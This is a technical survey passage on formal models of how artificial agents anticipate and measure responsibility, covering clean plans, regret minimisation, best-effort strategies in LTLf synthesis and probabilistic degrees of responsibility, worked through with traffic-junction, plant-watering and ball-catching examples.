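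The other two theorems concern passive responsibility. A plan is *clean* for a failure if the agent does not anticipate passive responsibility for that failure under the plan. The second theorem covers agents that can guarantee success when success is not already certain. Their clean plans are exactly the plans that guarantee success. A plan that guarantees success is clean because the failure never happens. If a plan allows the failure in some case, a plan that guarantees success would have prevented it in that case, so the agent would be passively responsible. Such an agent can therefore choose from the same plans whether it aims to guarantee success or to avoid passive responsibility.

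The third theorem covers even agents that cannot guarantee success alone. If every agent follows a plan that is clean for an avoidable failure, the failure does not happen, even if the agents cannot communicate. To see why, suppose that their plans do lead to the failure, although other plans from the same starting state would have led to success. If the agents switch one at a time from the failing plans to the successful ones, some switch must turn the failure into success. Just before that switch, the agent making it could have prevented the failure by changing its original plan, so that plan was not clean.

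The proof requires each agent to treat every mixture of the others' plans as possible. If each driver is certain that the other will wait, neither anticipates responsibility for a collision when it plans to move, and they collide.

An agent can choose a clean plan only if one exists. A clean plan must avoid the failure in every case in which any of the agent's plans would have avoided it, which is a demanding condition. *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2025) notes that strategies meeting this condition rarely exist, even when the agent can react to events. In matching pennies, for example, a player who wants a match has no clean plan, because whichever side the player chooses, the other may choose differently, and switching would then have produced a match.

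### The car that never moves

In Parker and colleagues' version of the dry junction, the first car can be sure of not being responsible for a collision only if it plans never to move, however many steps the plan covers. It does not know whether the second car has already crossed. If it plans to move at some step, the second car may still be waiting and may set off at the same step. The two would then collide, and the first car could have prevented the collision by staying where it was.

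Parker and colleagues illustrate their third theorem with the plan of staying still. If every driver follows it, nobody collides, even at a junction with more cars. But a car that never moves guarantees that it will not cross, whether or not the second car has gone. The only plan that frees the car from one kind of responsibility therefore makes it actively responsible, in the agentive sense as well, for never arriving.

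The car might instead put arriving first and look for a plan that is clean for failing to cross. If there is only one step, moving is clean, because when the other car moves too, waiting would not have got the first car across either. With two steps, no plan is clean. Each of the first car's plans can fail when the second car has not yet crossed:

| First car's plan | Second car's plan | Result | What would have got the first car across |
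|---|---|---|---|
| Move, then move or skip | Move, skip | Collision | Skip, move |
| Skip, move | Skip, move | Collision | Move, skip |
| Skip, skip | Skip, skip | First car never crosses | Move, skip |

These cases follow from Parker and colleagues' definitions but do not appear in their paper. The same argument covers longer horizons, since the second car can always set off at the same step as the first. So more time makes the problem worse, even though two steps are enough for the cars to cross safely one after the other. A simple priority rule would tell them which goes first, but neither car can work this out by examining its own responsibility.

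### Ranked values and excuses

An agent with several aims may have no plan that avoids responsibility for failing at any of them. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024) therefore ask, in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, how it can keep its responsibility as small as possible. Their example is Anna, a robot that cleans a shopping centre, and Ben, a customer who may get in her way. Anna has five jobs, including watering the plants and emptying the bins. In their model, an agent's values fall into ranked levels. To compare two histories, the agent counts the values satisfied at the top level and looks at a lower level only to break a tie.

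Suppose Anna did nothing, although she could have watered the plants or emptied the bins, but not both. She is responsible for each omission, but it would be unfair to hold her responsible for the two together. The 2024 definition avoids this by comparing what happened with one alternative at a time, while holding Ben's behaviour fixed. Anna's responsibility is the list of values on which the two histories differ, and anything she achieved that the alternative would have missed counts in her favour. Before acting, she considers the worst such list that each strategy could produce.

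Each list comes from a single history, which matters when the agent compares plans. *Anticipating Responsibility for Plan Selection* (Parker, 2023) gives an example with three values. Under one plan, the agent always violates exactly one value, and the other agent's choice determines which. Under a second plan, the agent always violates the two most important values. If the agent pools its violations from all possible histories, the first plan has three and the second has two, so the second looks better although it is worse in every case.

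Parker and colleagues prove that keeping the worst list as good as possible amounts to *minimising regret*, a rule that decision theorists proposed around 1950. For each strategy, the agent considers everything the others might do and finds the most its result could fall short of the best it could have achieved. It chooses the strategy for which this shortfall is smallest.

They also allow excuses. Suppose someone accuses Anna by pointing to a strategy that would have done better. She has an excuse if Ben could have acted so that her own strategy did better. Responsibility that remains after all such excuses is *inexcusable*. A strategy avoids inexcusable responsibility exactly when it is *non-dominated*, meaning that no alternative does at least as well in every case and better in some. At least one non-dominated strategy always minimises regret, because a strategy that dominates a regret-minimising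 one cannot have more regret.

So the agent always has a plan to choose, which is an advantage over looking for clean plans. Suppose that at the junction avoiding a collision ranks above getting across, that there is one step, and that neither car is across yet. Moving could lead at worst to an avoidable collision, while waiting could lead at worst to an avoidable failure to cross, so a car that minimises regret waits.

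But neither option dominates the other, so neither leaves the driver with inexcusable responsibility. A driver who moves and crashes can reply that the other car might have waited, in which case moving would have been better than waiting. This excuse holds even though she risked a crash to save a little time.

Parker and colleagues consider a stronger kind of excuse that would not help her, because it requires the possible gain to be at least as great as the loss. They set it aside because it can lead in a circle. Suppose Anna has three strategies and completes the following numbers of equally important tasks, depending on what Ben does:

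| | Ben's first option | Ben's second option | Ben's third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Strategy B | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Strategy C | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Strategy B can fall three tasks short of A but never beats it by more than two, so Anna has no strong excuse for choosing B over A. For the same reason, she has none for choosing C over B or A over C.

Ranking the values does not make the car cross the junction either. Suppose the cars must fix their plans in advance, as in the 2023 model, and have at least two steps. Any plan that includes a move can end in a collision that also stops the car from crossing, when moving at another step would have avoided both failures. If the car never moves, the worst it can regret is failing to cross. Never moving therefore minimises regret, even if crossing is ranked above avoiding a collision. It is also non-dominated among fixed plans,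 because each plan that includes a move does worse when the cars collide. These results are not in the paper but again follow from the published definitions. The problem arises because the car must choose in advance when to move, whereas the 2024 model lets agents react to what they see.

Parker and colleagues also have a doubt about regret. A strategy with a slightly worse worst case may have much less regret in most other cases, but "most" is hard to define because the model contains no information about which cases are likely. An experiment in their paper gives some idea of how much caution can lower an agent's score. Two agents each chose one of four actions, and the computer randomly selected which of four values each pair of actions would satisfy. Each pairing of agent types played 100,000 times. When both agents had the same priorities, two optimists, who chose by the best case, averaged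 33.2 points, while two regret-minimisers averaged 21.9. A planner that chose for both averaged 48.5. But with a partner who acted at random, the regret-minimiser averaged 13.7 and the optimist only 9. Parker calls the experiment preliminary, and its random one-step games have little in common with traffic. Still, the pattern makes sense, since a regret-minimiser prepares for anything the other agent might do, and so scores fewer points when the other is trying to help.

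### Checking a plan and finding one

Checking whether an agent anticipates passive responsibility under a given plan is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because, given a starting state, plans for the other agents and a better plan for the agent, a computer can quickly verify that the agent would be responsible. Contributive responsibility is easier to anticipate than to assign afterwards. The known method for assigning it searches through groups of agents and, for each group, checks everything the remaining agents could have done, which puts the problem in Σ₂ᴾ, one level above NP. Anticipating contributive responsibility is NP-complete because an agent anticipates it exactly when it anticipates passive responsibility.

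Grandi and colleagues find that the problem is harder, PSPACE-complete, for an earlier version of the same notion. It is harder because their input gives the horizon as a number, which can represent a very large number of steps in only a few digits. Parker and colleagues consider only histories of the same length as the plan, which the input lists step by step.

Parker and colleagues also outline how to run these checks with existing planning software by writing them in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard input format for planners. In their example, two agents each stand beside a table, and they fail if they do not lift both tables. The first agent skips and the second lifts. To test whether the first agent is passively responsible, they keep the second agent's action fixed and have the planner search for a way to lift both tables. The planner finds one in which the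 first agent also lifts, so the first agent is passively responsible.

A planner can check whether an agent anticipates passive responsibility by trying to solve a single problem that contains two copies of the world. In one copy, the agent follows its intended plan and the failure happens. In the other, the agent can act differently and the failure does not happen. The other agents must act identically in both. If the planner finds a solution from any possible starting state, the agent anticipates passive responsibility. The sample code for this check swaps the two goals for the table example, but the construction is sound. Planners of this kind do not allow nested temporal operators, so they cannot handle every outcome in the theory, and Parker and colleagues leave a full implementation to future work.

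Finding a plan that will not leave the agent responsible is a different task from checking a plan it already has. Testing every candidate is impractical for long plans, since four actions and 20 steps give about a trillion. Parker and colleagues leave the complexity of this search open. Deciding whether such a plan exists is in Σ₂ᴾ when the horizon is short enough to write the plan out, because a computer could guess a plan and then use an NP check to look for a case that leaves the agent responsible. De Giacomo and colleagues show that the search is 2EXPTIME-complete for strategies that react to events, so in the worst case it takes doubly exponential time.

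## What changes when the agent can react to events?

The cars in the last section had to decide in advance when to move. A driver who can watch the junction can do better by waiting until the other car has crossed. De Giacomo and colleagues extend anticipated responsibility to agents that can react in this way. In their example, a robot looks after a plant for one day. It decides whether to water the plant in the morning and again in the evening, and rain may fall at either time. The robot makes each decision before it knows whether it will rain, but by the evening it has seen the morning's weather.

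In the model, the weather also follows a strategy, which is a rule that determines whether it rains based on what the robot has done so far. The robot's strategy and the weather's strategy together determine what happens. Under some weather strategies, the rain depends on the robot's actions, which is odd for weather but normal for an environment that includes other people. A formula called the *environment specification* limits which weather strategies the robot has to consider. The specification "it can rain at any time" allows all of them. Under "it will surely rain", the robot cannot be actively responsible for the plant getting water, because the plant gets water whatever the robot does.

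Outcomes are formulas in the same temporal logic as before. A plan has a fixed length, but a strategy may take two steps on one occasion and 20 on another, as long as it always stops eventually.

### Winning, dominant and best-effort strategies

One strategy *dominates* another if it succeeds against every environment strategy against which the other succeeds. It *strictly* dominates the other if it also succeeds in some case where the other fails. A strategy is *winning* if it succeeds against everything the specification allows, *dominant* if it dominates every alternative, and *best-effort* if no alternative strictly dominates it. What the robot can achieve depends on the goal:

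- If the plant needs water at least once, watering in the morning is a winning strategy.
- If the plant must stay dry, no strategy is winning, because it may rain. Never watering is dominant, since it succeeds whenever any strategy would.
- If the plant needs water exactly once, no strategy is dominant. Never watering succeeds if it rains once, while watering in the morning succeeds if it stays dry. Both are best-effort.

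Rain counts as a separate watering, even if the robot waters at the same time.

For the last goal, a plan that is best-effort among fixed plans may no longer be best-effort when the robot can react. Suppose the robot waters only in the evening, whatever the morning was like. No other fixed plan strictly dominates this one. But a robot that can react could water in the evening only if the morning was dry. This strategy does the same thing as the fixed plan after a dry morning, and does better after a wet one, when watering is certain to give the plant too much but leaving it alone may still succeed. The reactive strategy therefore strictly dominates the fixed plan.

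Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, in *Reactive Synthesis of Dominant Strategies*, prove that every winning strategy is dominant and every dominant strategy is best-effort. They also prove that the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones if a winning strategy exists, and exactly the dominant ones if a dominant strategy exists. An agent that finds a best-effort strategy has therefore found a winning strategy if there is one, or failing that, a dominant strategy if there is one.

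### Why a best-effort strategy always exists

Checking a strategy against every possible alternative would be infeasible, but a simpler test uses the *value* of a history (what has happened so far). A history is *winning* if the agent can still guarantee success, *losing* if success has become impossible, and *pending* otherwise.

If the plant needs water exactly once, the day begins as pending. If the robot waters in the morning and it rains, the history is losing. If the robot waters and it stays dry, the history is pending, and it stays pending only if the robot leaves the plant alone in the evening. If the robot waits and the morning is dry, the history is also pending, but either action in the evening leaves success possible.

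A strategy is best-effort exactly when it guarantees success from every winning history that can arise under it and keeps success possible from every pending one. One can always build such a strategy. From a winning history, the agent follows a strategy that guarantees success. From a pending history, it takes the shortest route to success that the environment might allow, and reassesses after each response. From a losing history, it can do anything. *Best-Effort Synthesis*, by Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, turns this construction into an algorithm.

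### Responsibility with and without an excuse

De Giacomo and colleagues first consider a judge who knows the rule the weather follows and holds it fixed, just as the test for plans holds the other agents' plans fixed. Suppose the plant needs water exactly once, the robot waters it only in the morning, and the rule is that it rains only in the evening. The plant then gets water twice. The robot is passively responsible because, under the same rule, the plant would have got the right amount if the robot had never watered it.

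The robot's responsibility is *inexcusable* if an alternative that would have succeeded also dominates its strategy. Never watering does not dominate watering in the morning, because on a dry day never watering would have failed and watering in the morning would have succeeded. No other alternative dominates the robot's strategy either, so the robot has an excuse. *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* calls plain responsibility "weak" and inexcusable responsibility "strong".

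As with ranked values, a best-effort strategy, meaning one that no alternative strictly dominates, never leaves the agent with inexcusable responsibility. If it did, some alternative would have succeeded where the agent failed and done at least as well against every other environment strategy, so it would strictly dominate the agent's strategy. Conversely, if a strategy is not best-effort, some alternative strictly dominates it, and the agent has no excuse in the cases where its own strategy fails and that alternative would have succeeded.

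In practice, a judge sees only what happened that day. De Giacomo and colleagues hold the robot responsible on an observed history if it would be responsible under at least one weather rule that fits the history, so every doubt about the rule counts against the robot. Suppose the robot waters in the morning, and it rains only in the evening. The robot is responsible because some rule fits these events and would have let it succeed, even though it might have rained twice if the robot had not watered, in which case nothing could have helped. In effect, the robot is passively responsible for a failure if a different action at any point would have left success possible.

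The published definition of inexcusable responsibility on a history conflicts with the theorem meant to characterise it. The definition compares strategies under all the weather that was possible beforehand, while the theorem, on which the algorithm relies, considers only weather that fits the observed day. If the robot never waters and the day stays dry, it has an excuse under the definition, because never watering would have been the right strategy if there had been a single shower. The theorem excludes that shower, so watering in the morning strictly dominates never watering, and the robot has no excuse.

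The same thing happens after every failure. The agent's strategy fails against every environment strategy consistent with the failed history, so any alternative that succeeds against at least one of them strictly dominates it. Under the theorem's test, an agent that is passively responsible is therefore always inexcusably responsible too, even if it played a best-effort strategy, which the definition would excuse. This follows from the definitions in both versions of the paper, though neither version states it.

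### When the agent can avoid passive responsibility altogether

A dominant strategy is the counterpart of a clean plan, so an agent that can react to events avoids plain passive responsibility exactly when it follows a dominant strategy.

Aminof and colleagues give the condition for a dominant strategy to exist. Whenever the agent cannot guarantee success, there must be at most one action that keeps success possible. The robot meets this condition if the plant must stay dry, because any watering makes the goal unreachable. It does not meet the condition if the plant needs water exactly once, because both actions keep success possible in the morning.

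The condition is so demanding that one of the paper's examples fails it. A vacuum cleaner can clean one of two rooms at each step, and must clean any room in the same step it gets dirty. The proposed dominant strategy is to clean room A if it is dirty and otherwise room B. When both rooms are clean, this strategy chooses B, but the model allows an environment that dirties both rooms at the next step only if the robot chose B. Cleaning A would have succeeded against that environment. The strategy is dominant only if whether a room gets dirty doesn't depend on what the robot does.

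Several agents with dominant strategies may also fail together. In *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness*, Finkbeiner and Passing use a version of dominance in which the environment does not react to the agent. They note that combining such strategies is guaranteed to give a dominant joint strategy for *safety* goals, which require that something never happens, but not for goals that require something to happen eventually.

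### Changing strategy along the way

With a fixed deadline, an agent can replan as often as it likes, provided that each new strategy is best-effort from that point on. The test for best effort applies to one history at a time, and each action preserves the value of the history. An agent that reaches a winning history is therefore still in one when time runs out, which means it has succeeded.

Without a deadline, replanning can fail completely. Suppose the robot only has to water the plant once, on any day it likes. "Water tomorrow" is a winning strategy today, and will be again tomorrow. A robot that readopts it every morning always has a winning strategy but never waters the plant. Zhu and De Giacomo prove in *Synthesis of Maximally Permissive Strategies for LTLf Specifications* that an agent may choose freely among actions that keep success guaranteed, as long as it eventually switches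 to actions that bring success closer at every step. Safety goals don't require this switch. Rerunning the algorithm above on an unchanged model also causes no problem, because the algorithm always assigns the same action to the same situation.

A strategy can also stop being best-effort when the robot learns more about its environment. If the plant needs water exactly once and it may rain, never watering is best-effort. If a forecast then rules out rain, never watering is certain to fail, and the robot needs a new strategy. Aminof and colleagues show that winning and dominant strategies remain so when the environment specification becomes tighter, while best-effort strategies may not. They also cite a partial remedy. If the designer can list a series of ever tighter specifications in advance, some strategy is best-effort under all of them.

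### Finding and checking strategies

To find a best-effort strategy, the algorithm translates the goal and the environment specification into *automata*, machines that read events one at a time and track only the information needed to evaluate the formulas. For the plant, this is the time of day and whether it has been watered never, once or more than once. It then combines the automata into a game board and works backwards from the successful positions to find those from which the agent can guarantee success. A separate search finds the positions from which the agent can succeed if the environment cooperates. The agent follows a strategy that guarantees success wherever it can, and otherwise takes a route that might succeed if there is one.

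Running a strategy on this board and testing every position it can reach shows whether it is best-effort. Checking for plain passive responsibility resembles the planning method that uses two copies of the world, but here the environment must behave the same way in both copies only until the agent's actions differ.

De Giacomo and colleagues establish how hard these problems are:

| Problem | In the length of the outcome formula | In the length of the environment specification |
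|---|---|---|
| Check active responsibility | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Check anticipated passive responsibility | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Check anticipated inexcusable responsibility | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

Every check takes time polynomial in the size of the strategy. Checking passive responsibility on an observed history is as hard as anticipating it, and takes time polynomial in the length of the history. Finding a strategy that avoids passive responsibility is 2EXPTIME-complete, and so is finding one that avoids inexcusable passive responsibility.

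PSPACE problems need a moderate amount of memory but may take a long time to solve. For a 2EXPTIME-complete problem, the time can grow roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where *n* is the length of the formula, and no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in the worst case. For *n* = 3 this is 256, for *n* = 5 about 4 billion, and for *n* = 6 about 18 billion billion. The growth comes from the automaton, which may need that many states to track everything the formula could still require.

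Looking for a best-effort strategy is no harder in this sense than looking for a winning one, which may not exist. Aminof and colleagues add that the computationally demanding step of building the automata is often manageable in practice. *Engineering an LTLf synthesis tool* (Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program for finding winning strategies that outperforms earlier programs on its benchmarks, partly because it starts solving the game before it has finished constructing it.

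A designer must keep the environment specification separate from the goal. If the two are combined into the single goal "either the environment breaks its specification or the agent succeeds", a best-effort strategy can make the agent fail even when the environment meets its specification. Aminof and colleagues show this with the *Star Wars* droid C-3PO, whose captors scrap any worker that stops loading boxes. A best-effort strategy for the combined goal may have him load nothing at the first step, because this does well against captors who break their own rules, even though captors who follow them are certain to scrap him.

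### How much harm best effort allows

*Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* argues that an agent should always choose a best-effort strategy. But some strategies count as best-effort for weak reasons. Suppose again that the plant needs water exactly once. If the weather does not depend on the robot's actions, waiting through the morning and then watering only if it stayed dry succeeds on every day when watering in the morning would, and also on days when it rains only in the morning. Watering in the morning still counts as best-effort, because the model also allows weather that reacts to the robot. For example, it might stay dry all day if the robot waters in the morning, but rain both morning and evening otherwise. In that case, only watering in the morning succeeds.

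An environment specification that leaves the weather open cannot rule out that the rain depends on the robot's actions in ways that thwart it. The specification describes one course of events at a time, so it cannot require that the rain would have been the same if the robot had acted differently. Other researchers compare strategies only against environments that do not react to the agent, a restriction that Aminof and colleagues call severe. This restriction suits weather but not traffic, where other drivers react to the agent.

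Nor does best effort limit the probability of harm. Suppose the chance of rain is 10 per cent in the morning and, independently, 10 per cent in the evening. The definitions then give these results for the goal of exactly one watering:

| Strategy | Best-effort? | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Water in the evening only if the morning was dry | Yes | 0.90 |
| Water only in the morning | Yes | 0.81 |
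| Water only in the evening | No | 0.81 |
| Never water | Yes | 0.18 |

A robot that never waters fails on 82 per cent of days but always has an excuse. A robot that waters every evening fails on only 19 per cent of days, but has no excuse when it waters after a wet morning. An agent that aims only to avoid inexcusable responsibility would never water, even though it would then fail more than four times as often.

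The size of the harm does not count either, because a goal is simply met or missed. Slightly overwatering a plant is as much a failure as letting it die of thirst. Ranking the goals helps. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2025) lets a designer list increasingly demanding goals, such as watering at least once and then exactly once. At every point, the agent guarantees as many goals as it can and keeps as many of the rest as possible within reach. Such strategies always exist. This rule requires the robot to water after a dry morning if it has not yet done so, which excludes never watering.

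Replacing yes-or-no goals with numerical ones brings new difficulties. Pauly, Raskin and Van den Bogaard (2018) show that a strategy can then be strictly dominated even though no undominated strategy dominates it, so an agent may be able to keep improving its strategy without ever reaching a best-effort one. *Beyond Winning Strategies* (2024) finds that undominated strategies can be over-optimistic in games with costs, and proposes strategies that are both winning and undominated.

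A specification could instead include some information about the probabilities. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that knows only a range for each probability. The agent first finds the strategies with the best expected result under the worst probabilities in the range, then picks one that no other strategy strictly dominates. The paper proves that such a strategy always exists when the uncertainty in each state is independent of the uncertainty in the others. If the robot knew only that the chance of rain was between 5 and 20 per cent in each half of the day, this method would make it wait and water only after a dry morning. That strategy succeeds with probability at least 0.8, whereas watering in the morning could succeed with probability as low as 0.64.

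## How is responsibility measured when chance affects the outcome?

The robot that never watered its plant always had an excuse because the definitions did not account for the probability of rain. Two frameworks for concurrent stochastic games do account for probabilities, and they replace the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of responsibility. Mu and colleagues define the degree as a ratio of two probabilities. Mu and Najib instead measure how far the agents raise the probability of the outcome above the lowest level they could achieve together, and divide that amount among the agents. An agent that limits its degree under the first definition may still run almost any risk. The second definition is more closely tied to risk, but it also has gaps.

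### Strategies as unknowns

Both frameworks represent the agents' strategies as unknowns in an equation. In Mu and colleagues' example, someone repeatedly throws a ball to two players, and each player can catch or skip. If both try to catch the ball, they collide. If both skip, the ball drops. If only one tries to catch it, that player scores. Suppose the first player skips with probability x₁ and the second with probability x₂. A throw then ends in a collision with probability (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) and in a drop with probability x₁x₂.

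This gives a *parametric Markov chain*, a chance process whose transition probabilities are formulas in adjustable parameters. In a larger model, each agent has one parameter for every action in every state. Each parameter must lie between 0 and 1, and an agent's parameters for a given state must add up to 1. An analyst can then derive a single formula for the probability of an outcome and use it to see how that probability changes with each strategy. For example, the chance of at least one collision or drop in two throws is 1 − (1 − p)², where p = x₁x₂ + (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂). If both players toss a coin to decide, p is 1/2 and the chance is 3/4.

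To state requirements on such a model, Mu and colleagues extend *probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic* (PATL), a language for describing what a group of agents can achieve and with what probability. PATL+R adds expected rewards and degrees of responsibility. For example, a formula might require that the two players can keep the chance of a collision within two throws below 0.1, or that the first player's degree of responsibility for a collision stays below 0.3. Mu and Najib's language, PATL-SR, is almost the same but uses the degree of responsibility that they define. In both languages, an outcome concerns either the next step or a fixed number of steps.

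PATL cannot express every kind of limit. In *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities in Stochastic Multi-agent Systems*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) give the example of a group that can always keep the chance of leaving a safe region at the next step below 0.1, and they propose a different logic for such requirements. A limit on each step is much weaker than the same limit on a whole course of events. If the chance of leaving were 0.1 at every step, the chance of staying in the region for ten steps would be about 0.35.

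### Degrees as ratios

Mu and colleagues build on Parker and colleagues' active and passive responsibility. They start from a joint plan, which lists the actions of every agent, and compare it with everything that could happen when the agents choose at random according to their strategies:

- active degree = P(the agent follows the plan and the outcome happens) / P(the outcome happens)
- passive degree = P(the others follow the plan and the outcome does not happen) / P(the outcome does not happen)

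If the outcome is unavoidable, the active degree of responsibility is zero. Otherwise, it is the probability that the agent followed the plan, given that the outcome happened. The passive degree is zero if no plan can bring the outcome about. Otherwise, it is the probability that the others followed the plan, given that the outcome did not happen.

Suppose that the plan is for both players to catch, that the outcome is a collision, and that each player skips with probability x. To find the first player's passive degree, hold the second player to catching. The players then avoid a collision only if the first skips, and the probability that the first skips and the second catches is x(1 − x). The probability of no collision at all is 1 − (1 − x)², which equals x(2 − x). The degree is therefore

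x(1 − x) / x(2 − x) = (1 − x) / (2 − x).

The published example has a different denominator, 1 − x + x². It includes the probability of a collision, which the definition leaves out, and omits the case in which only the second player skips. The two formulas give very different results when a collision is likely:

| Chance that each player skips | Chance of a collision | Passive degree from the definition | Passive degree from the printed formula |
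|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

Even with the correct denominator, the degree never exceeds 1/2. It approaches 1/2 as x approaches zero and a collision becomes certain. At exactly x = 0 the ratio is 0/0, so its value has to be set by convention. A designer who capped each player's passive degree at 1/2 would therefore not rule out any level of risk in this game.

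The problem is worse when the players behave differently. The first player's passive degree is then x₁(1 − x₂) divided by the probability of no collision. Suppose the second player catches half the time:

| Chance that the first player skips | Chance of a collision | First player's passive degree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

These figures follow from the published definition but are not in the paper. An agent that tried to minimise its passive degree would make the harm more likely. The first player can reduce its degree to zero by going for the ball every time, which makes a collision as likely as possible. The top of the fraction is the probability that the first player avoids a collision by skipping, which is zero if it never skips.

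The active degree does not limit risk either. One outcome in the paper, that the players drop the ball or the second player scores, occurs exactly when the first player skips. If the plan is for the first player to skip, that player's active degree is 1, whether it skips nine times in ten or once in a thousand. For a collision, each player's active degree is also 1 under the plan to catch, because a collision happens only when both catch. Yet neither is actively responsible in Parker and colleagues' sense, since catching does not guarantee a collision. The formula for the degree depends on whether the outcome is avoidable, but not on whether the agent's actions guarantee it.

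### Counting, probability and entropy

*Measuring Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2024) calculates similar ratios in three ways: by counting the possible courses of events, by adding up their probabilities, or by using *entropy*, which here measures how fast the number of possible courses grows with each step. In its example, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each defects with probability 1/4. The outcome is that, within a given number of rounds, either both players cooperate or only the second does. In the last round of the plan, the first player defects and the second cooperates.

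The first player's active degree is 1/2 by counting and 1/4 by probability, and by entropy it approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows. But "both cooperate or only the second does" means that the second player cooperates, and the first player has no influence over that. The 1/4 is the first player's own chance of defecting. All three measures therefore assign a degree of responsibility to an agent that makes no difference to the outcome.

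Mu and Oren introduced entropy because probabilities can become uninformative over very long periods. Suppose both players choose by tossing a coin in every round. One requirement is that they always make the same choice, and another is that they make different choices at least once in every 100 rounds. The first is much harder to meet, but the probability of meeting either tends to zero as the number of rounds goes to infinity.

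Entropy distinguishes a requirement to match in every round from a requirement to differ once in 100 rounds. With four combinations of actions in each round, unrestricted play has an entropy of log₂ 4, or 2 bits per round. If the players must always match, only two combinations remain, so the entropy is 1 bit per round. If they must differ once in 100 rounds, it is about 1.99 bits. *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2026) gives the corresponding figures as fractions of the maximum, 0.5 and just under 1.

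This is a reason to use entropy for behaviour that never ends, but a weak one for agents that plan a fixed number of steps. Over 1,000 rounds, two coin-tossing players have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of always matching but are almost certain to differ at least once in every 100 rounds, so probability clearly distinguishes the two requirements. Entropy also ignores how likely each action is, which matters a great deal to an agent trying to limit harm. Mu and Oren leave the connection between their measures and the Shapley value to future work.

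### The rise above the unavoidable minimum

Mu and Najib's degree of responsibility measures how much an agent adds to the probability of the outcome. A group's value is the lowest probability of the outcome that the other agents can achieve while the group keeps to its strategies. The empty group's value is the *unavoidable minimum*, and the Shapley value divides the increase above this minimum among the agents.

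At the icy junction, suppose that neither car brakes. The groups have these values:

| Cars held to not braking | What the other cars do | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both brake | 0.12 |
| First car | Second car brakes | 0.6 |
| Second car | First car brakes | 0.2 |
| Both | Nothing left to choose | 1 |

The first car raises the value from 0.12 to 0.6 if it joins first, a rise of 0.48, and from 0.2 to 1 if it joins second, a rise of 0.8. Its degree of responsibility is the average of the two rises, 0.64. The second car adds 0.08 if it joins first and 0.4 if it joins second, so its degree is 0.24. The first car's degree is higher because its brakes are better, so it does more damage by not using them.

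The two degrees add up to 0.88, which is the crash probability of 1 minus the unavoidable 0.12. This property, called *efficiency*, holds in general. In every order of joining, the rises add up to the actual probability minus the unavoidable minimum, so their averages do too. Mu and Najib also prove that their degree keeps the Shapley value's *symmetry* (equal shares for equal contributions) and *null-player* property (nothing for an agent that adds nothing). The null-player property fixes the fault in the cooperation example, where the first player would now have no responsibility for the second player's choice. They also claim sub-additivity and monotonicity, which concern how the degree changes when the outcome does.

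A car that always brakes also has degree zero. Requiring it to brake does not raise the chance of a crash, because it would brake anyway if it were trying to prevent one. The measure is therefore zero both for agents with no influence and for agents that already do the safest thing in every group. The same method can be used to assign credit for a good outcome. If both cars brake, their degrees for getting past safely are again 0.64 and 0.24.

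No degree can be negative, because holding one more agent to its strategy leaves the others fewer ways to prevent the outcome, so the lowest achievable probability cannot fall. Together with efficiency, this limits risk in a way the ratios do not. If each of *n* agents keeps its degree at or below *d*, the probability of the outcome is at most the unavoidable minimum plus *n* × *d*. With two cars and a limit of 0.05 each, the chance of a crash is at most 0.22. This bound holds only if every agent keeps to the limit, since one careful car cannot stop the other from adding to the risk.

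### Cars that brake some of the time

Now let the first car brake with probability x₁ and the second with probability x₂. The first car's brakes work 80 per cent of the time, so it fails to stop with probability 1 − 0.8x₁. The second car's brakes work 40 per cent of the time, so it fails to stop with probability 1 − 0.4x₂. The chance of a crash is the product of the two. With the same averaging as before, Mu and Najib's definition gives these degrees:

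- first car: (1 − x₁)(0.64 − 0.16x₂)
- second car: (1 − x₂)(0.24 − 0.16x₁)

Each car can lower its degree of responsibility by braking more often, whatever the other does. In this game, the measure therefore encourages the right behavior in both cars, unlike the passive ratio in the ball game.

Each car's degree of responsibility also depends on what the other car does. If the second car never brakes, its degree is 0.24 when the first car never brakes either, but only 0.08 when the first car always does. To keep its degree at or below 0.1 whatever the first car does, the second car must brake at least 58 per cent of the time. If it knows that the first car always brakes, it can stay within that limit without ever braking.

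An agent's degree of responsibility can be smaller than the risk it adds in its actual situation. When the first car keeps going, the second car's failure to brake raises the chance of a crash by 0.4, from 0.6 to 1. The second car's degree is only 0.24 because the Shapley value averages this increase with the 0.08 it would add if the first car braked. An agent that used the degree to estimate the harm it could prevent would therefore underestimate the value of braking when the other car keeps going.

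### What responsible agents would choose

Both frameworks use a *Nash equilibrium* to predict how the cars will behave. This is a strategy profile in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. In Mu and Najib's version, each agent maximises its expected payoff minus λ times its degree of responsibility. In their example, the first car gets 3 for braking and 2 for continuing. The second car, which is in more of a hurry, gets 1 for braking and 3 for continuing. In a crash, the first car loses 3 and the second loses 1.

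The first car brakes even if λ is zero, because braking both pays more and makes a crash less likely. The second car then compares its two options:

| | Second car brakes | Second car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from the action | 1 | 3 |
| Expected cost of a crash | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Degree of responsibility | 0 | 0.08 |
| Utility | 0.88 | 2.8 − 0.08λ |

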